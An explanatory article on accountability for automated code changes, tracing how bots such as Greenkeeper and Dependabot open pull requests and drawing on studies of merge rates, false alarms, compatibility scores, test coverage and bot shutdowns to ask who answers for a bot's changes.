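# What a decade of software bots teaches about accountability for coding agents

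## Bots, pull requests and what accountability means here

Open-source projects keep their source code and its full history in shared repositories, which anyone can read but only a smaller group can change. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, hosts many of them. A project's maintainers have the authority to accept or refuse changes to it. Since about 2015, many of the changes they receive have come from programs. Repository bots raise the version numbers of outdated libraries, compress images, comment on test coverage and close inactive discussions. More recently, coding agents, which are built on language models, have begun to write and submit their own changes.

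When one of these changes breaks something, a person still has to explain how it got in and fix the problem. Finding that person requires knowing the steps a change goes through on GitHub and the record each step leaves.

### One change, from proposal to repair

A web project might, for example, use someone else's library to handle dates. When a new version comes out, somebody proposes moving the project to it. The proposer creates a separate line of work called a branch, edits the version number there and saves the edit as a commit. Git, the version-control program underneath GitHub, stores a name, an email address, a time and a message with each commit. The name comes from the committer's own settings, so it doesn't prove who made the commit.

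The proposer then opens a pull request, which is a proposed code change submitted for review. Maintainers may merge (accept) it, close it or leave it open. GitHub records the account that opened it, the time and the exact lines that would change. Farrag and Saber (2026) observed in *Where Accountability Lives* that bots use the same mechanism. A bot's pull request therefore leaves the same kind of record as a person's.

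Next, continuous integration (CI) automatically builds and tests each proposed change. A project can make some of these checks compulsory, and under the rules in GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, those must pass on the latest commit. CI leaves a record of a pass or a fail for one version of the code. A pass means only that the project's existing tests did not fail. If none of them covers February 29, the new library can mishandle leap years and still pass.

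People may then review the pull request. According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, a reviewer can comment, approve or request changes, and the conversation stays in the pull request's timeline. Some projects keep a file that lists "code owners" for each part of the code, and GitHub can automatically ask those people for a review. Anyone with read access can review, but where a project requires approvals, only those from people with write or admin permission count, according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*.

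Farrag and Saber point out that an approval shows that an authorized party took an action the platform stores as approval, but not what that party understood. A reviewer who spent an hour on the library's release notes and one who glanced at the green check mark can leave identical entries. Careful review is often about something other than bugs. Farrag and Saber cite a count of 570 review comments at Microsoft, of which 29 percent concerned code improvements and 14 percent concerned defects. They also cite research on three large projects in which components whose changes drew little review participation had more defects after release. This is only a correlation, but it gives some reason to worry about approvals without discussion.

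If a maintainer merges a pull request, GitHub records which account merged it and when. Researchers usually report the merge rate, the share of pull requests that maintainers merge. Some pull requests are neither accepted nor rejected. A pull request or a bot is called abandoned when nobody follows up on it any longer.

Suppose the dates go wrong a week after the merge. A maintainer can press a button to undo it, which opens a new pull request and requires write permission, as GitHub's *Reverting a pull request* explains. The repair therefore has its own author, checks and reviews, and a later reader can see who undid the change. It is harder to establish who should have caught the fault, which raises the questions of who launched the software that proposed the change, under whose name it acted, what anyone checked before accepting its work, and who dealt with the consequences. The pull request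 page shows the name fairly well but the rest only in part, since a bot account's name need not reveal who switched the bot on or chose its settings.

### What counts as a bot

A repository bot is a program that acts in a code repository by fixed rules, usually through its own account, though researchers have not agreed on a definition. Wessel, Wiese and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Disturb Me*, start from an earlier description of a bot as an interface between users and services, typically a conversational one. A chat assistant fits that description better than a program that silently updates libraries. Other researchers, especially those doing large-scale counts, treat every contribution that no human made directly as a bot's.

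*An Empirical Study of Bots in Software Development* (Erlenhov, de Oliveira Neto and Leitner, 2020) draws on 21 interviews with developers and 111 survey responses to describe three typical users, who differ in what they think a bot is. "Charlie" thinks it is something you chat with, "Alex" thinks it is something that works without prompting on a job a human would otherwise do, and "Sam" expects it to be clever. Among the 60 respondents who had used bots, 29 came closest to Charlie, 11 to Alex and 8 to Sam, while 12 fitted none of them. Respondents could also find the same function more bot-like as a standalone tool than as part of an existing system. One interviewee said that adding an icon and "some googly eyes" changes how people react.

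The definition of a bot matters because it determines what ends up in the data. Erlenhov et al. (2022) tested this directly in *Dependency management bots in open-source systems*. They took a dataset of more than 13 million commits that other researchers had attributed to bots, ranked the accounts behind them by how many GitHub organizations used them, and merged duplicates to get 54 distinct tools. They then used a flow chart to check whether each tool does a software engineering task, uses chat or voice, needs a human to start it, and produces nontrivial code or analysis. The chart also covered how the tool fits into existing systems and whether it posts to team channels.

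Ten of the 54 tools qualified as bots. Bors, whose usual name includes "bot", failed because it acts only when a developer triggers it. Most of the others that failed were scripts of the kind developers have used for decades. Nine of the ten that qualified were dependency bots, which watch the outside libraries a project uses and open pull requests when newer versions appear. The original dataset was meant to separate human work from everything else, so including the other 44 tools was not an error. But anyone who uses it to generalize about bots is generalizing mostly from scripts and dependency bots. A dataset of commits also cannot reveal bots that only comment or welcome newcomers. Erlenhov et al. often could not tell from public documentation whether a tool used chat.

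They then followed five dependency bots (Dependabot, Greenkeeper, Renovate, Depfu and Pyup) through 93 projects. In 72 of the projects, or 77 percent, maintainers had used or at least tried two or more of the five. They rarely kept two running together for long. In the 54 projects that used exactly two, the bots overlapped in 242 of 1,783 months, often around the time of a switch from one to the other. Maintainers merged about three-quarters of Renovate's pull requests and 17 percent of Depfu's, although the bots do much the same work, so it is risky to quote a single "bot merge rate".

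To learn why projects adopted or dropped bots, Erlenhov et al. coded 181 excerpts from 109 issues and pull requests. People adopting a bot hoped mainly for better software, through security updates and bug fixes. All 15 excerpts about benefits came from discussions of adoption. People switching bots talked most about features and ease of use. Of the 11 excerpts about getting rid of a bot, six concerned noise, meaning bot activity that maintainers find unwanted, excessive or distracting. In several projects, the bot's first batch of updates was so large that maintainers put it off for months. By then the batch was out of date, and they discarded the bot and started over with another. Eleven excerpts is a small sample, and it excludes any maintainers who removed a bot without discussing it.

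A coding agent works differently from all of these. It is a system built on a language model that plans, writes and submits code changes with little step-by-step direction. *An Exploratory Study of Bot Commits* (2020) found that rule-following bots mostly update a few files at a time. A maintainer can learn such a bot's rule once and check each new change against it. A coding agent starts from a task in ordinary language, chooses which files to change, runs the code, fixes errors and opens an agentic pull request, meaning one whose code an agent wrote. Its next pull request may change different files for different reasons, so the reviewer has to work out what each one does.

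### How common bots became

*The power of bots* (Wessel, De Souza and colleagues, 2018) sampled 351 popular GitHub projects and found bots in 93 of them, or 26 percent. (The match with the 93 projects in the dependency study is a coincidence.) *The Secret Life of Bots in Pull Requests* (Wei, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found bots in 30 percent of 128 projects at the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. It broke 16,989 pull requests down into 436,057 activities and traced 22,208 of those, about 5 percent, to 29 bot accounts. Commenting made up 77 percent of the bot activity.

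Bots had only a small presence, five percent, in the conversation around Apache's pull requests, but they opened a large share of new pull requests across GitHub. In *Bots Don't Mind Waiting, Do They?*, Wyrich, Ghit and colleagues (2021) examined 20.6 million pull requests from January 2019 to May 2020 and found that 4,654 bot accounts had created a third of them. Most of that third came from a few library updaters, and the four busiest bot accounts produced more than 80 percent of it.

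Wyrich and colleagues also found that maintainers merged 37 percent of bot pull requests and 73 percent of human ones. Humans commented on 2 percent of the bots' pull requests and 23 percent of other people's. Most of the bots' pull requests were library updates, while the human ones were of every kind. A bot such as Dependabot also closes its own pull request once a newer update makes it obsolete, which lowers the merge rate without any maintainer refusing anything. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that maintainers are prejudiced against bots. Erlenhov et al., who looked only at pull requests and issues that involved dependency bots in some way, saw no clear difference in how long bot and human ones took to close.

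### Who answers for a change

Accountability is an identifiable party's duty to explain a change, answer questions about it and bear the consequences. The idea comes from the study of government. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, complained that the word had become a catch-all for good intentions and proposed a narrow meaning. An actor must explain and justify some conduct to a forum, meaning whoever the actor answers to. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. These can be informal, such as a damaged reputation, and they need not actually follow, but if they aren't possible, Bovens considers the actor to be only volunteering information.

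In the date-library example, the actor might be the maintainer who merged the update, and the forum might be the other maintainers, the project's users or an employer. If users ask why nobody tested leap years, and the maintainer owes them an answer and could lose merge rights over it, all the elements of accountability are present. A public timeline alone does not supply them. Bovens separates accountability from transparency because open records help a forum but do not create one. He also separates it from control in advance. A compulsory test, for example, can block a bad change without anyone having to justify anything.

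Several neighboring ideas are easy to confuse with this.

- **Authorship** identifies who or what wrote the change. A bot can be the recorded author of a commit, and it cannot owe anybody an explanation.
- **Legal liability** concerns what a court could order someone to do or pay. Bovens treats courts as one forum among several, alongside professional peers and the public. A maintainer with no legal exposure at all may still have to answer to the project.
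- **Code ownership** can mean copyright, or it can mean a name in the code owners file. The name brings requests for review. It does not settle who answers for a change that the named person never looked at.

GitHub's terms of service that took effect on April 27, 2026 allow only humans to create accounts. A person may set up a "machine account" for automated tasks, and although several people may direct it, its owner is "ultimately responsible" for what it does. GitHub can therefore hold the owner to its terms, but this rule does not require the owner to explain anything to the maintainers of somebody else's project. Wikipedia's rules, as Wessel and colleagues describe them, come closer to requiring such an explanation. A bot there must have "bot" in its username and a discussion page describing what it does, and any member of the community can turn it off.

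Even when a bot's owner is on file, several people may have contributed to a bad merge. One may have written the bot, another installed it, a third chosen its settings and a fourth approved the update. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the whole organization to account, or the person at the top, or every member, or each individual in proportion to what they did. He finds the last option the fairest, but it requires knowing who did what, and an approval with no content is poor evidence of that.

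Sometimes nobody is clearly responsible for following up on a change or a bot, which creates an ownership gap. Before their large count, Wyrich and other colleagues had run a bot for 41 days in a student development team, where it proposed small structural improvements to the code. All the students they interviewed found it useful, but very few felt responsible for it, and some of its pull requests stayed open for a week or more. The bot could not pester people for reviews the way students could pester one another. One student team proves little about software in general, but the researchers suggested that people feel less responsible when others are present, which is hardly unique to students.

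### Trust that fits the tool

Whoever takes responsibility for a bot's work must decide how closely to check it. Trust calibration is how closely people's reliance on a tool matches its reliability. A maintainer over-relies on a bot by merging every update that passes its automated checks in a project with hardly any tests, and under-relies on it by ignoring months of sound security updates because an early one broke the build.

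The developers Erlenhov and colleagues interviewed mostly had no difficulty trusting a bot to restart a server or rerun a test, but they were warier when it modified code. One of them, a security architect, would let bots do most things in a fully tested project. On this view, trust in a bot depends largely on the project's tests, so the same bot can deserve more trust in one repository than in another.

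Merge rates alone are weak evidence of calibration. If maintainers merge 37 percent of a bot's pull requests, they may be rejecting good work, accepting bad work, or choosing well from a mixed lot. Telling these apart requires knowing whether each change was sound, and merge counts don't record that.

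## Greenkeeper: a bot that opened more updates than maintainers would merge

A software dependency is code that a program needs and somebody else maintains, such as the date library in the earlier example. JavaScript projects usually get theirs from npm, a public registry of packages. Each project has a file called package.json that lists its dependencies and the versions it accepts. Version numbers have three parts by convention. In 2.3.4, the 2 goes up when an update may break existing code, the 3 when it adds features, and the 4 when it only fixes bugs.

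An entry in package.json can name one exact version or a range. A project that lists "^1.0.0" accepts any version from 1.0.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0, so a fresh installation may bring in code that nobody on the project has tried. Naming an exact version prevents this, but the project then misses every bug fix until someone edits the file.

Neighbourhoodie, a Berlin software company, launched Greenkeeper in 2015 to do that editing. When a new version of a dependency appeared on npm, the bot changed the version number and opened a pull request, which then went through whatever tests and review the project had.

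According to Greenkeeper's *Documentation*, a person first installed the app on a GitHub account and chose which repositories it could access. The bot then opened an initial pull request that updated everything at once, and in most cases it started work only after a maintainer merged that request. GitHub's record of the merge therefore usually shows who switched the bot on. Greenkeeper then acted under its own name and attached a special status check to its pull requests so that maintainers could tell them apart from an impostor's.

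Greenkeeper opened a pull request for every release, which became a problem when packages were released very often. Its users complained of "trigger happy" package authors. One example was request, a library for making web requests, whose developers published several versions within a few minutes, with commit messages such as "oops. forgot to remove debug" and, shortly afterwards, "remove trailing comma". A burst like that could send three to five pull requests to every project that used both the package and the bot, and each project's maintainers had to decide what to do with them, even when the change was trivial.

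### More upgrades and few merges

*Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?* (Mirhosseini and Parnin, 2017) compared three groups of JavaScript projects on GitHub, 7,470 in total. One group used Greenkeeper, another displayed a David-DM badge that turned red on the project's front page when dependencies were out of date, and the third used neither. Mirhosseini and Parnin excluded copies of other projects, projects with no stars and projects with fewer than 20 commits. They then went through the history of each package.json and classified the version changes as upgrades or downgrades.

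| | Greenkeeper | Badge | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 2,578 | 3,619 | 1,273 |
| Average upgrades per dependency | 3.56 | 3.11 | 2.26 |
| The same, minus reversals | 3.24 | 2.91 | 2.16 |
| Average days between updates | 85 | 113 | 114 |
| Average stars | 360 | 337 | 186 |

Projects with the bot upgraded 1.6 times as often as projects with neither tool, and projects with the badge 1.4 times as often. Half of the Greenkeeper projects used version 4 of lodash, a popular toolkit, compared with about 30 percent in each of the other groups. But only three of the seven packages that Mirhosseini and Parnin examined closely showed a statistically significant difference in versions.

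Maintainers merged only about a third of Greenkeeper's pull requests, whereas a later study found that they merged about 65 percent of Dependabot's security updates. Having tests made little difference to Greenkeeper's merge rate, which was 32 percent for pull requests with a build on Travis CI, a testing service that most of these projects used, and 26 or 27 percent for those without one. Mirhosseini and Parnin report both of the latter figures.

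Twenty-four percent of the builds failed, which accounts for less than half of the pull requests that maintainers didn't merge. If the other 76 percent passed and maintainers merged 32 percent of all pull requests, they closed or ignored at least 44 percent of all pull requests despite passing builds. They also merged 2 percent of the pull requests with failing builds, in some cases because they wanted to test the change more thoroughly by hand.

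A project can upgrade more often with Greenkeeper and still merge only a small share of the bot's pull requests. Suppose a project makes 10 upgrades a year by hand, then installs Greenkeeper and, over the next year, gets 48 pull requests and merges 16. It now upgrades 1.6 times as often, with a merge rate of one in three. A burst of releases lowers the merge rate even for a diligent maintainer, who may merge only the last of four versions and close the other three pull requests.

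Projects sometimes reversed their upgrades. The Greenkeeper group made 136,459 upgrades and 22,063 downgrades, or about one downgrade for every six upgrades. (Mirhosseini and Parnin describe downgrades as at least ten times rarer than upgrades, which their own totals don't support.) On average, the downgrade came two or three days after the upgrade. These totals cover every version change in package.json, including changes people made by hand, and narrowing a range, say from any 1.x to 1.0.x, also counts as a downgrade. Still, when someone reverses an upgrade within days, the most likely reason is that it broke something the tests had missed.

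The study can't show that Greenkeeper caused the extra upgrades, because projects chose the bot themselves. Mirhosseini and Parnin acknowledge that experienced developers may be more likely both to install such tools and to keep dependencies current. The projects with neither tool were also less popular, with about half as many stars. The badge group is a fairer comparison, because its projects were nearly as popular as the Greenkeeper ones and somebody there had also taken an interest in dependencies. The bot's advantage over that group is smaller, at about 14 percent more upgrades.

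### Suspicion and fatigue

To find out why developers hesitate, Mirhosseini and Parnin surveyed 62 of them. They reached 55 through programming forums and contacts at large companies. They found the other seven, all Greenkeeper users, through the bot's pull requests that a developer had closed, so this group may lean toward people who had refused an update.

The respondents worried most about changes that break existing code, understanding what an update would do, and the work of adapting to it. They worried least about keeping track of new versions, which Greenkeeper did for them while leaving them the harder work.

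Mirhosseini and Parnin use the term "upgrade suspicion" for the distrust developers feel toward updates after a bad one. One developer had updated a large library to fix some bugs, got several nasty new ones, and asked, "If everything is working now, why would I touch it?" Another had updated Nodemailer, a library for sending email, and found that its built-in settings for Gmail and other services had moved into separate plugins. Email was a minor feature of that project, so the developer settled for an older version that still worked. Rarely used features often have no tests, so a passing build does little to reassure a developer who has had a bad update. Every new pull request raises the suspicion again, even if the update is harmless.

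A separate problem is notification fatigue, in which people who get too many alerts start to ignore even the ones that matter. Respondents valued timely notices but expected to end up ignoring or resenting them, and one complained of "too many darn notifications". Later researchers included complaints like this in a broader theory of bot noise. Given the choice, 54 percent preferred something passive, such as a badge or a dashboard, and 46 percent preferred an automated tool. One developer had the opposite worry, that less experienced engineers would feel compelled to keep everything up to date and spend their time on updates instead of building anything new.

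Mirhosseini and Parnin propose three remedies, which they call argumentation, transparency and confidence.

Argumentation means that a pull request should include evidence for the change, such as whether other projects kept the same update or rolled it back. Greenkeeper's pull requests listed commit messages. Some users wanted proper release notes, though one user already found the text "too busy".

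Transparency means the bot should show how far it has got, so that a person can take over when it can go no further. The maintainers who merged failing updates to finish the work themselves were already taking over, with little help.

Confidence here means an estimate of an update's risk, which could draw on how often other projects reversed the update and whether the project's tests cover the library functions the project uses. If a project relies on a database library's sort function but never tests it, an update that rewrites sorting would count as risky even if the build passed. The estimate would help maintainers decide how much to trust each update.

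Neighbourhoodie took a more direct approach and had the bot send less. In the later design that Greenkeeper's documentation describes, the bot still tested each new release on a separate branch. If the release fell within the range the project already accepted and the tests passed, the bot deleted the branch and told nobody. If the tests failed, it opened an issue, a GitHub discussion thread for reporting a problem. It opened a pull request only for versions outside the accepted range, and it updated that pull request when further versions followed, so a burst of releases would produce at most one.

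### False alarms and the people who sorted them out

The quieter design still produced a lot of issues. Rombaut, Cogo and colleagues (2023), in *There's no Such Thing as a Free Lunch*, collected 93,196 issues that Greenkeeper had opened in 9,632 projects between October 2016 and June 2020. They found that in a typical project, the bot opened half of all issues from its first issue onward, or 41.7 percent in a typical busier project. Across all the projects, Greenkeeper opened about 14 percent of issues, but that figure includes issues from before the bot arrived and gives more weight to large projects.

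Many of these issues were false alarms, because the tests had failed for some reason other than the update. After most failures, Greenkeeper put the dependency back to its previous version, which developers call pinning, and ran the tests again. If the update was to blame, the tests should then have passed, but they passed in only 32 percent of the attempts.

Rombaut and colleagues read the build logs for 381 of the failed attempts. They found code that broke the project's own style rules, tests that were already failing, missing files and expired credentials. In about a tenth of the cases, the problem was a mismatch between package.json and the lockfile, which records the exact versions installed. Early versions of Greenkeeper changed package.json without updating the lockfile, so the bot could cause the failure it was reporting.

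The share of issues that were noise is hard to estimate. Rombaut and colleagues put the minimum at 1.8 percent, based on comments in which developers called an issue a false alarm. But developers commented on only 9.3 percent of the bot's issues, so this figure must miss most false alarms. Counting every failed pinning attempt as noise gives 54.5 percent. The true share could be even higher, because a test that fails at random can fail on the update and pass on the retry. The higher figure seems closer to the truth because it depends on what happened when the bot removed the update, not on whether a developer commented.

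This also weakens Mirhosseini and Parnin's argument that the 24 percent of builds that failed showed developers were right to be suspicious. Some of those builds may have failed because the project was already broken.

While an issue stayed open, Greenkeeper kept testing new releases and posting the results. The bot wrote 96.8 percent of all comments on its issues. Among issues where the pinning attempt had failed and a new release later came out, 91 percent never got a passing result. On those issues, the bot kept reporting that the tests were failing without explaining why.

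The projects' own developers had to work that out. A later release of the dependency got the tests passing again in only about 7 percent of the issues. Rombaut and colleagues found 2,044 commits linked to the bot's issues. Of these, 56 percent changed only the files that list dependencies, often by a single line, and most of the changes moved to a newer version rather than an older one. The rest also involved source code, settings or test configuration. These figures don't measure the time developers spent finding what to change.

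About 82 percent of Greenkeeper's issues were closed, roughly the same share as for the projects' other issues. Rombaut and colleagues conclude that developers were highly responsive, but that may be too generous. Neighbourhoodie's technical notes on the bot's code say that Greenkeeper closed its own issue once a later check passed, so a closed issue doesn't prove that a person looked at it. Of the issues that stayed open, 99 percent, or roughly 16,000, had no comment or linked commit from any developer. Most of these projects would have a record of who turned the bot on, but that doesn't mean anyone had agreed to read the issues it opened.

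### The shutdown

By 2019 Greenkeeper had much larger competitors. GitHub bought Dependabot that year, and the security company WhiteSource bought Renovate. For January 2019 to May 2020, Wyrich and colleagues counted 134,218 pull requests from Greenkeeper and about 4.2 million from Dependabot's two accounts. Greenkeeper's quieter design explains part of that gap, but users had also clearly moved to its competitors.

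On March 5, 2020, Neighbourhoodie (2020) announced that Greenkeeper would close on June 3, giving users 90 days' notice. The company cited the two acquisitions and said its developers had spent six months building update features for Snyk, another security company. Both firms called the arrangement a partnership, though Erlenhov et al. and Rombaut and colleagues describe it as an acquisition. Greenkeeper's code would remain open source, but Neighbourhoodie would no longer invest in it.

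Neighbourhoodie left it to maintainers to move their projects to Snyk, because moving them automatically would have meant giving Snyk access to their source code. According to Greenkeeper's shutdown notice, if maintainers chose to move, the bot would remove its open issues and pull requests, submit a final pull request to delete its badge and settings, and then disable itself.

For projects that did nothing, the bot stopped opening issues and pull requests, and Neighbourhoodie said it would delete its access tokens, which would end its access to their code. It left existing branches, issues and pull requests in place, saying it couldn't know whether maintainers still wanted to merge them. These were then abandoned, since the bot that had opened them no longer existed. They were enough of a nuisance that an outside group, form8ion, published a tool called *remove-greenkeeper* to remove them.

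Snyk's service worked differently from Greenkeeper. Berman and Mckean (2020), in *Snyk partners with the makers of Greenkeeper*, explained that it would wait until a release was 21 days old, mainly to avoid malicious versions published from a stolen account, but also to let a burst of hasty releases settle. Users could limit the number of open pull requests, and the service skipped major versions by default. It did not work directly with a project's CI as Greenkeeper had, so maintainers who relied on Greenkeeper's background testing lost it.

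Other users looked for different replacements. On June 1, two days before the shutdown, GitHub announced in *Keep all your packages up to date with Dependabot* (2020) that it was extending its built-in bot from security fixes to ordinary updates. A migration tool, *Migrate Greenkeeper to Dependabot*, came with a warning to expect many more pull requests, because Dependabot by default also proposed updates within the version range a project already accepted. A developer writing for INNOQ (2020), a consulting firm, couldn't get Dependabot to work as expected and decided to write a scheduled script instead.

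Maintainers who missed the announcement could easily have missed the shutdown too. Under Greenkeeper's later design, hearing nothing usually meant that new releases within the accepted range had passed the project's tests. After June 3, maintainers heard nothing because the bot had stopped checking.

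## Dependabot: what maintainers rely on when they merge automatic updates

Dependabot does much the same job as Greenkeeper, but for many more programming languages. The original version, later known as Dependabot Preview, appeared in 2017. GitHub launched a built-in version in June 2020 and shut the old one down in 2021.

The built-in bot offers two services. Version updates move a dependency to its latest release. Someone has to turn them on by adding a settings file, dependabot.yml, to the repository, so the project's history usually shows who did it. Security updates respond to GitHub's database of known vulnerabilities by moving a dependency to the lowest version without the flaw, and they don't need a settings file. *Investigating the Resolution of Vulnerable Dependencies with Dependabot Security Updates* (Mohayeji, Agaronian and colleagues, 2023) reports that GitHub switched them on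 automatically in repositories that met certain conditions, so a project could get the bot without anyone there asking for it. In both cases, the pull requests come from Dependabot's own account, and the project's maintainers have to decide whether to merge them and have to repair whatever breaks.

A maintainer deciding whether to merge an automatic update could rely on the project's own tests, how the update went in other projects, the library's release notes, or how well earlier updates turned out.

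### Most updates merged within hours

*Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He et al., 2022) covers 1,823 active GitHub projects that had used version updates. It draws on 502,752 regular pull requests, which are those that did not fix a known vulnerability, and a survey of 131 developers, about 11 percent of those emailed. Maintainers merged 70 percent of the regular pull requests, with a median wait of about four hours. That wait includes the time the pull request sat unread, so the review itself was usually shorter.

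Dependabot's merge rate is more than double Greenkeeper's, but the comparison favors Dependabot because He and colleagues only included projects that had merged at least ten of its pull requests. That leaves out maintainers who tried the bot and ignored it. On the other hand, Dependabot closes its own outdated pull requests, which lowers the rate. The bot itself had closed nine of the ten closed pull requests that He and colleagues examined.

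The typical project had received 204 pull requests from the bot. The five packages the bot updated most often were mainly development tools, such as code checkers, which help programmers write the software but usually don't run in the finished product.

### Measuring how far behind a project is

He and colleagues also wanted to know whether projects became more up to date. They measured this with technical lag, the time between the release of the version a project uses and the release of the newest version. They averaged this over all the dependencies the project lists directly. Suppose a project has three dependencies: the first is current, the second is a version from March 1 when the newest came out on March 31, and the third is 120 days behind. The project's technical lag is (0 + 30 + 120) / 3, or 50 days. Because the measure compares release dates, the second dependency counts as 30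 days behind in both April and June if no newer version appears.

In 613 JavaScript projects, mean dependency lag fell from 49 days on the day they adopted Dependabot to 25 days three months later, and the median fell from 14 days to 4. But the mean had already dropped from 74 to 49 days in the three months before adoption. That earlier drop came from the 216 projects where lag was shrinking, while lag was growing in 303 others.

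To separate the effect of adoption from the existing trend, He and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design. This method fits one straight line to the measurements before an event and another to those after it, then estimates the gap between the two lines at the moment of the event. In words, their equation was:

> lag = starting level + (daily trend × days since measurement began) + (a jump that applies only after adoption) + (change in the daily trend × days since adoption) + error

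The estimated lag fell by 31 days at adoption, a statistically significant drop. Neither trend term was significant. The fitted equation gives a lag of about 60 days just before adoption and 29 just after. The fit is loose, since the fitted line after adoption ends at about 13 days, where the measured mean was 25.

A bigger problem is that maintainers choose when to adopt the bot. Someone who has decided to clean up a project's dependencies may install Dependabot and update a dozen libraries by hand in the same week, and the method would count all of those updates as an effect of adoption. He et al. acknowledge that they did not account for other differences between projects. Still, the bot probably helped. About 91 percent of the developers they surveyed agreed that it kept their dependencies up to date, although some used it only as a reminder and did the updates themselves.

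### The compatibility score

Some Dependabot pull requests carry a badge with a compatibility score, which is meant to help maintainers decide whether to merge. GitHub's *Dependabot security updates* defines the score as the percentage of CI runs that passed when other public projects made the same update. If 40 projects move a date library from version 2.3.4 to 2.4.0 and the tests pass in 38 of them, the score is 95 percent.

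Rombaut, Cogo and Hassan (2024) explain in *Leveraging the Crowd for Dependency Management* which CI runs count toward Dependabot's badge. The project must have CI, and its tests must have passed before the update. Runs are tallied separately for each exact pair of old and new versions, so an update from 2.3.3 to 2.4.0 has its own tally. A run counts whether or not anyone merged the update. The badge reads "unknown" if there are fewer than five qualifying runs.

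The score is a good test of trust calibration because maintainers who rely on it sensibly should merge most updates with high scores, be wary of low ones, and look for other evidence when there is no score. He et al. found the following merge rates.

| Compatibility score | Pull requests | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 485,501 | 70% |
| Below 80% | 1,321 | 30% |
| 80% to below 90% | 1,605 | 67% |
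| 90% to below 95% | 1,794 | 73% |
| 95% to below 100% | 2,228 | 84% |
| 100% | 10,303 | 80% |

Only 3.4 percent of the pull requests had a score. Maintainers merged about 75 percent of those and 70 percent of the rest, so having a score made little difference overall. For the great majority of merges, they must have relied on something else.

The low merge rate for scores under 80 percent could come from failed builds rather than from maintainers reading the badge, because an update that breaks the tests in many other projects will often break them in the maintainer's own project too. Scores also change as more results come in, and He and colleagues couldn't recover the score a maintainer would have seen at the time. In the survey, 26 percent of developers agreed that the scores were effective when available, 28 percent disagreed, and the rest were neutral. One developer who used Dependabot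 a lot had not known that the scores existed.

Oddly, updates with a perfect score did slightly worse than those just below it. A perfect score can rest on as few as five runs, whereas a score between 95 and 100 percent requires at least 20 (19 passes and one failure). But the badge doesn't show the number of runs, so maintainers probably weren't responding to that number directly. Updates with many runs tend to involve popular libraries, which maintainers may trust more anyway.

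In both studies, most version pairs had no usable score, but the share with one differed. Rombaut and colleagues found enough runs for 17 percent of the version pairs they looked up, while He and colleagues found a score for only 0.5 percent. Part of the difference is that Rombaut and colleagues left out pairs with no qualifying runs. They also counted the underlying runs, whereas He and colleagues recorded what the badge displayed, and some badges showed "unknown" even where plenty of test results existed. When He and colleagues asked why, Dependabot's developers replied that the information was confidential.

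### How much a perfect score proves

A simple calculation illustrates why the number of runs matters. It does not come from either study, and it assumes that the runs are independent and that the update is equally likely to fail in every project.

If *p* is that chance, the probability that 10 runs all pass is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which 10 passes in a row would happen only 5 percent of the time, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26 percent. So after 10 runs without a failure, a true failure rate of one in four is still plausible. The bound is 45 percent after five clean runs, the minimum for a badge, and about 6 percent after 50.

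Rombaut and colleagues make the same point by comparing an update that passed 5 runs out of 5 with one that passed 99 out of 100. The first gets the better badge, but the second has far more evidence in its favor, because its upper bound is below 5 percent under the assumptions above. They also calculated 90 percent confidence intervals for the real scores. For half of the scores based on at least five runs, the far end of the interval was more than 15 percentage points from the score. They recommend showing the interval next to the score.

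The calculation also rests on generous assumptions. Projects built from the same template may share the same gaps in their tests, in which case 50 runs provide less evidence than 50 independent runs would. The calculation bounds only how often tests fail, and an update can break something without failing a test. If tests catch only half of all breakages, the upper bound on the breakage rate after 50 clean runs is about 12 percent instead of 6.

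Some of the checks behind the scores don't test anything relevant. Rombaut and colleagues classed 11 percent of check runs as useless for judging an update, such as those that only add a label to the pull request. About 1 percent of the pull requests that counted toward scores had only useless checks, and 94 percent of those passed, compared with 88 percent of those with at least one build check. Projects that tested nothing therefore raised the scores a little. A maintainer's own pull request can also count toward the score. In the paper's hypothetical example, a developer with limited tests merges an update because of its 100 percent score, then learns that the score was based on five runs, including her own.

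A project's history with Dependabot predicts merges better than the compatibility score does. Rombaut and colleagues trained models to predict which pull requests maintainers would merge and rated them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model using only the compatibility score reached 0.62. One using the project's history with Dependabot reached 0.76, and its most useful predictor was how many of the bot's pull requests the project had merged before. The two models covered different sets of pull requests, but a combined model still did clearly better than the score alone when tested on updates that had a score. Maintainers who have merged many of these updates without trouble seem to keep merging them.

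### Merging when the tests pass

In the survey by He and colleagues, 85 percent of respondents agreed that they respond quickly to a Dependabot pull request if it can be safely merged. He and colleagues take "safely" to mean that the tests pass, and the written answers support this. One developer wrote, "I almost never have to look at Dependabot PRs because I have tests." Six respondents said the bot works well only in projects with good tests.

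Many projects have poor tests or none. Only 38 percent of the Dependabot pull requests that Rombaut and colleagues collected had CI checks, compared with 71 percent in He and colleagues' sample of more active projects. Where tests exist, they often miss faults in dependencies. *Leveraging the Crowd for Dependency Management* cites an experiment in which Hejderup and Gousios planted artificial faults in libraries and ran the tests of projects that used them. On average, the tests caught 47 percent of the faults in direct dependencies and 35 percent of those in indirect ones (the libraries that a project's libraries depend on). Artificial faults may be easier or harder to catch than real ones, but a passing build is clearly weak evidence that an update is safe.

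According to *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026), Spotify reported in September 2026 that an automatic dependency upgrade had passed its existing safety checks and then failed after deployment to users.

Maintainers merged 28 percent of the pull requests with failed CI in data from Rombaut and colleagues, who suggest that these maintainers knew the failures had nothing to do with the updates. That explanation fits Greenkeeper's many false alarms, but a merge alone doesn't show why someone ignored a failure.

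Passing tests mean least when the project doesn't use the dependency. In *A Longitudinal Analysis of Bloated Java Dependencies*, Soto-Valero, Durieux and Baudry (2021) traced which libraries the code in 435 Java projects called. In the 143 projects with Dependabot commits, maintainers accepted 3,168 updates from the bot, and 716 of them (22.6 percent) were to direct dependencies that the project never called. These updates couldn't break anything in the project's own code, so the tests had nothing to detect. The maintainers gained little from them and would have done better to delete the dependencies.

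Developers' own updates were also to unused dependencies 22.0 percent of the time, so careless merging of bot pull requests isn't to blame for this. People evidently don't check whether they need a library before updating it, whoever proposes the update. A bot makes the mistake easier to repeat, but it could also check for unused libraries before opening a pull request.

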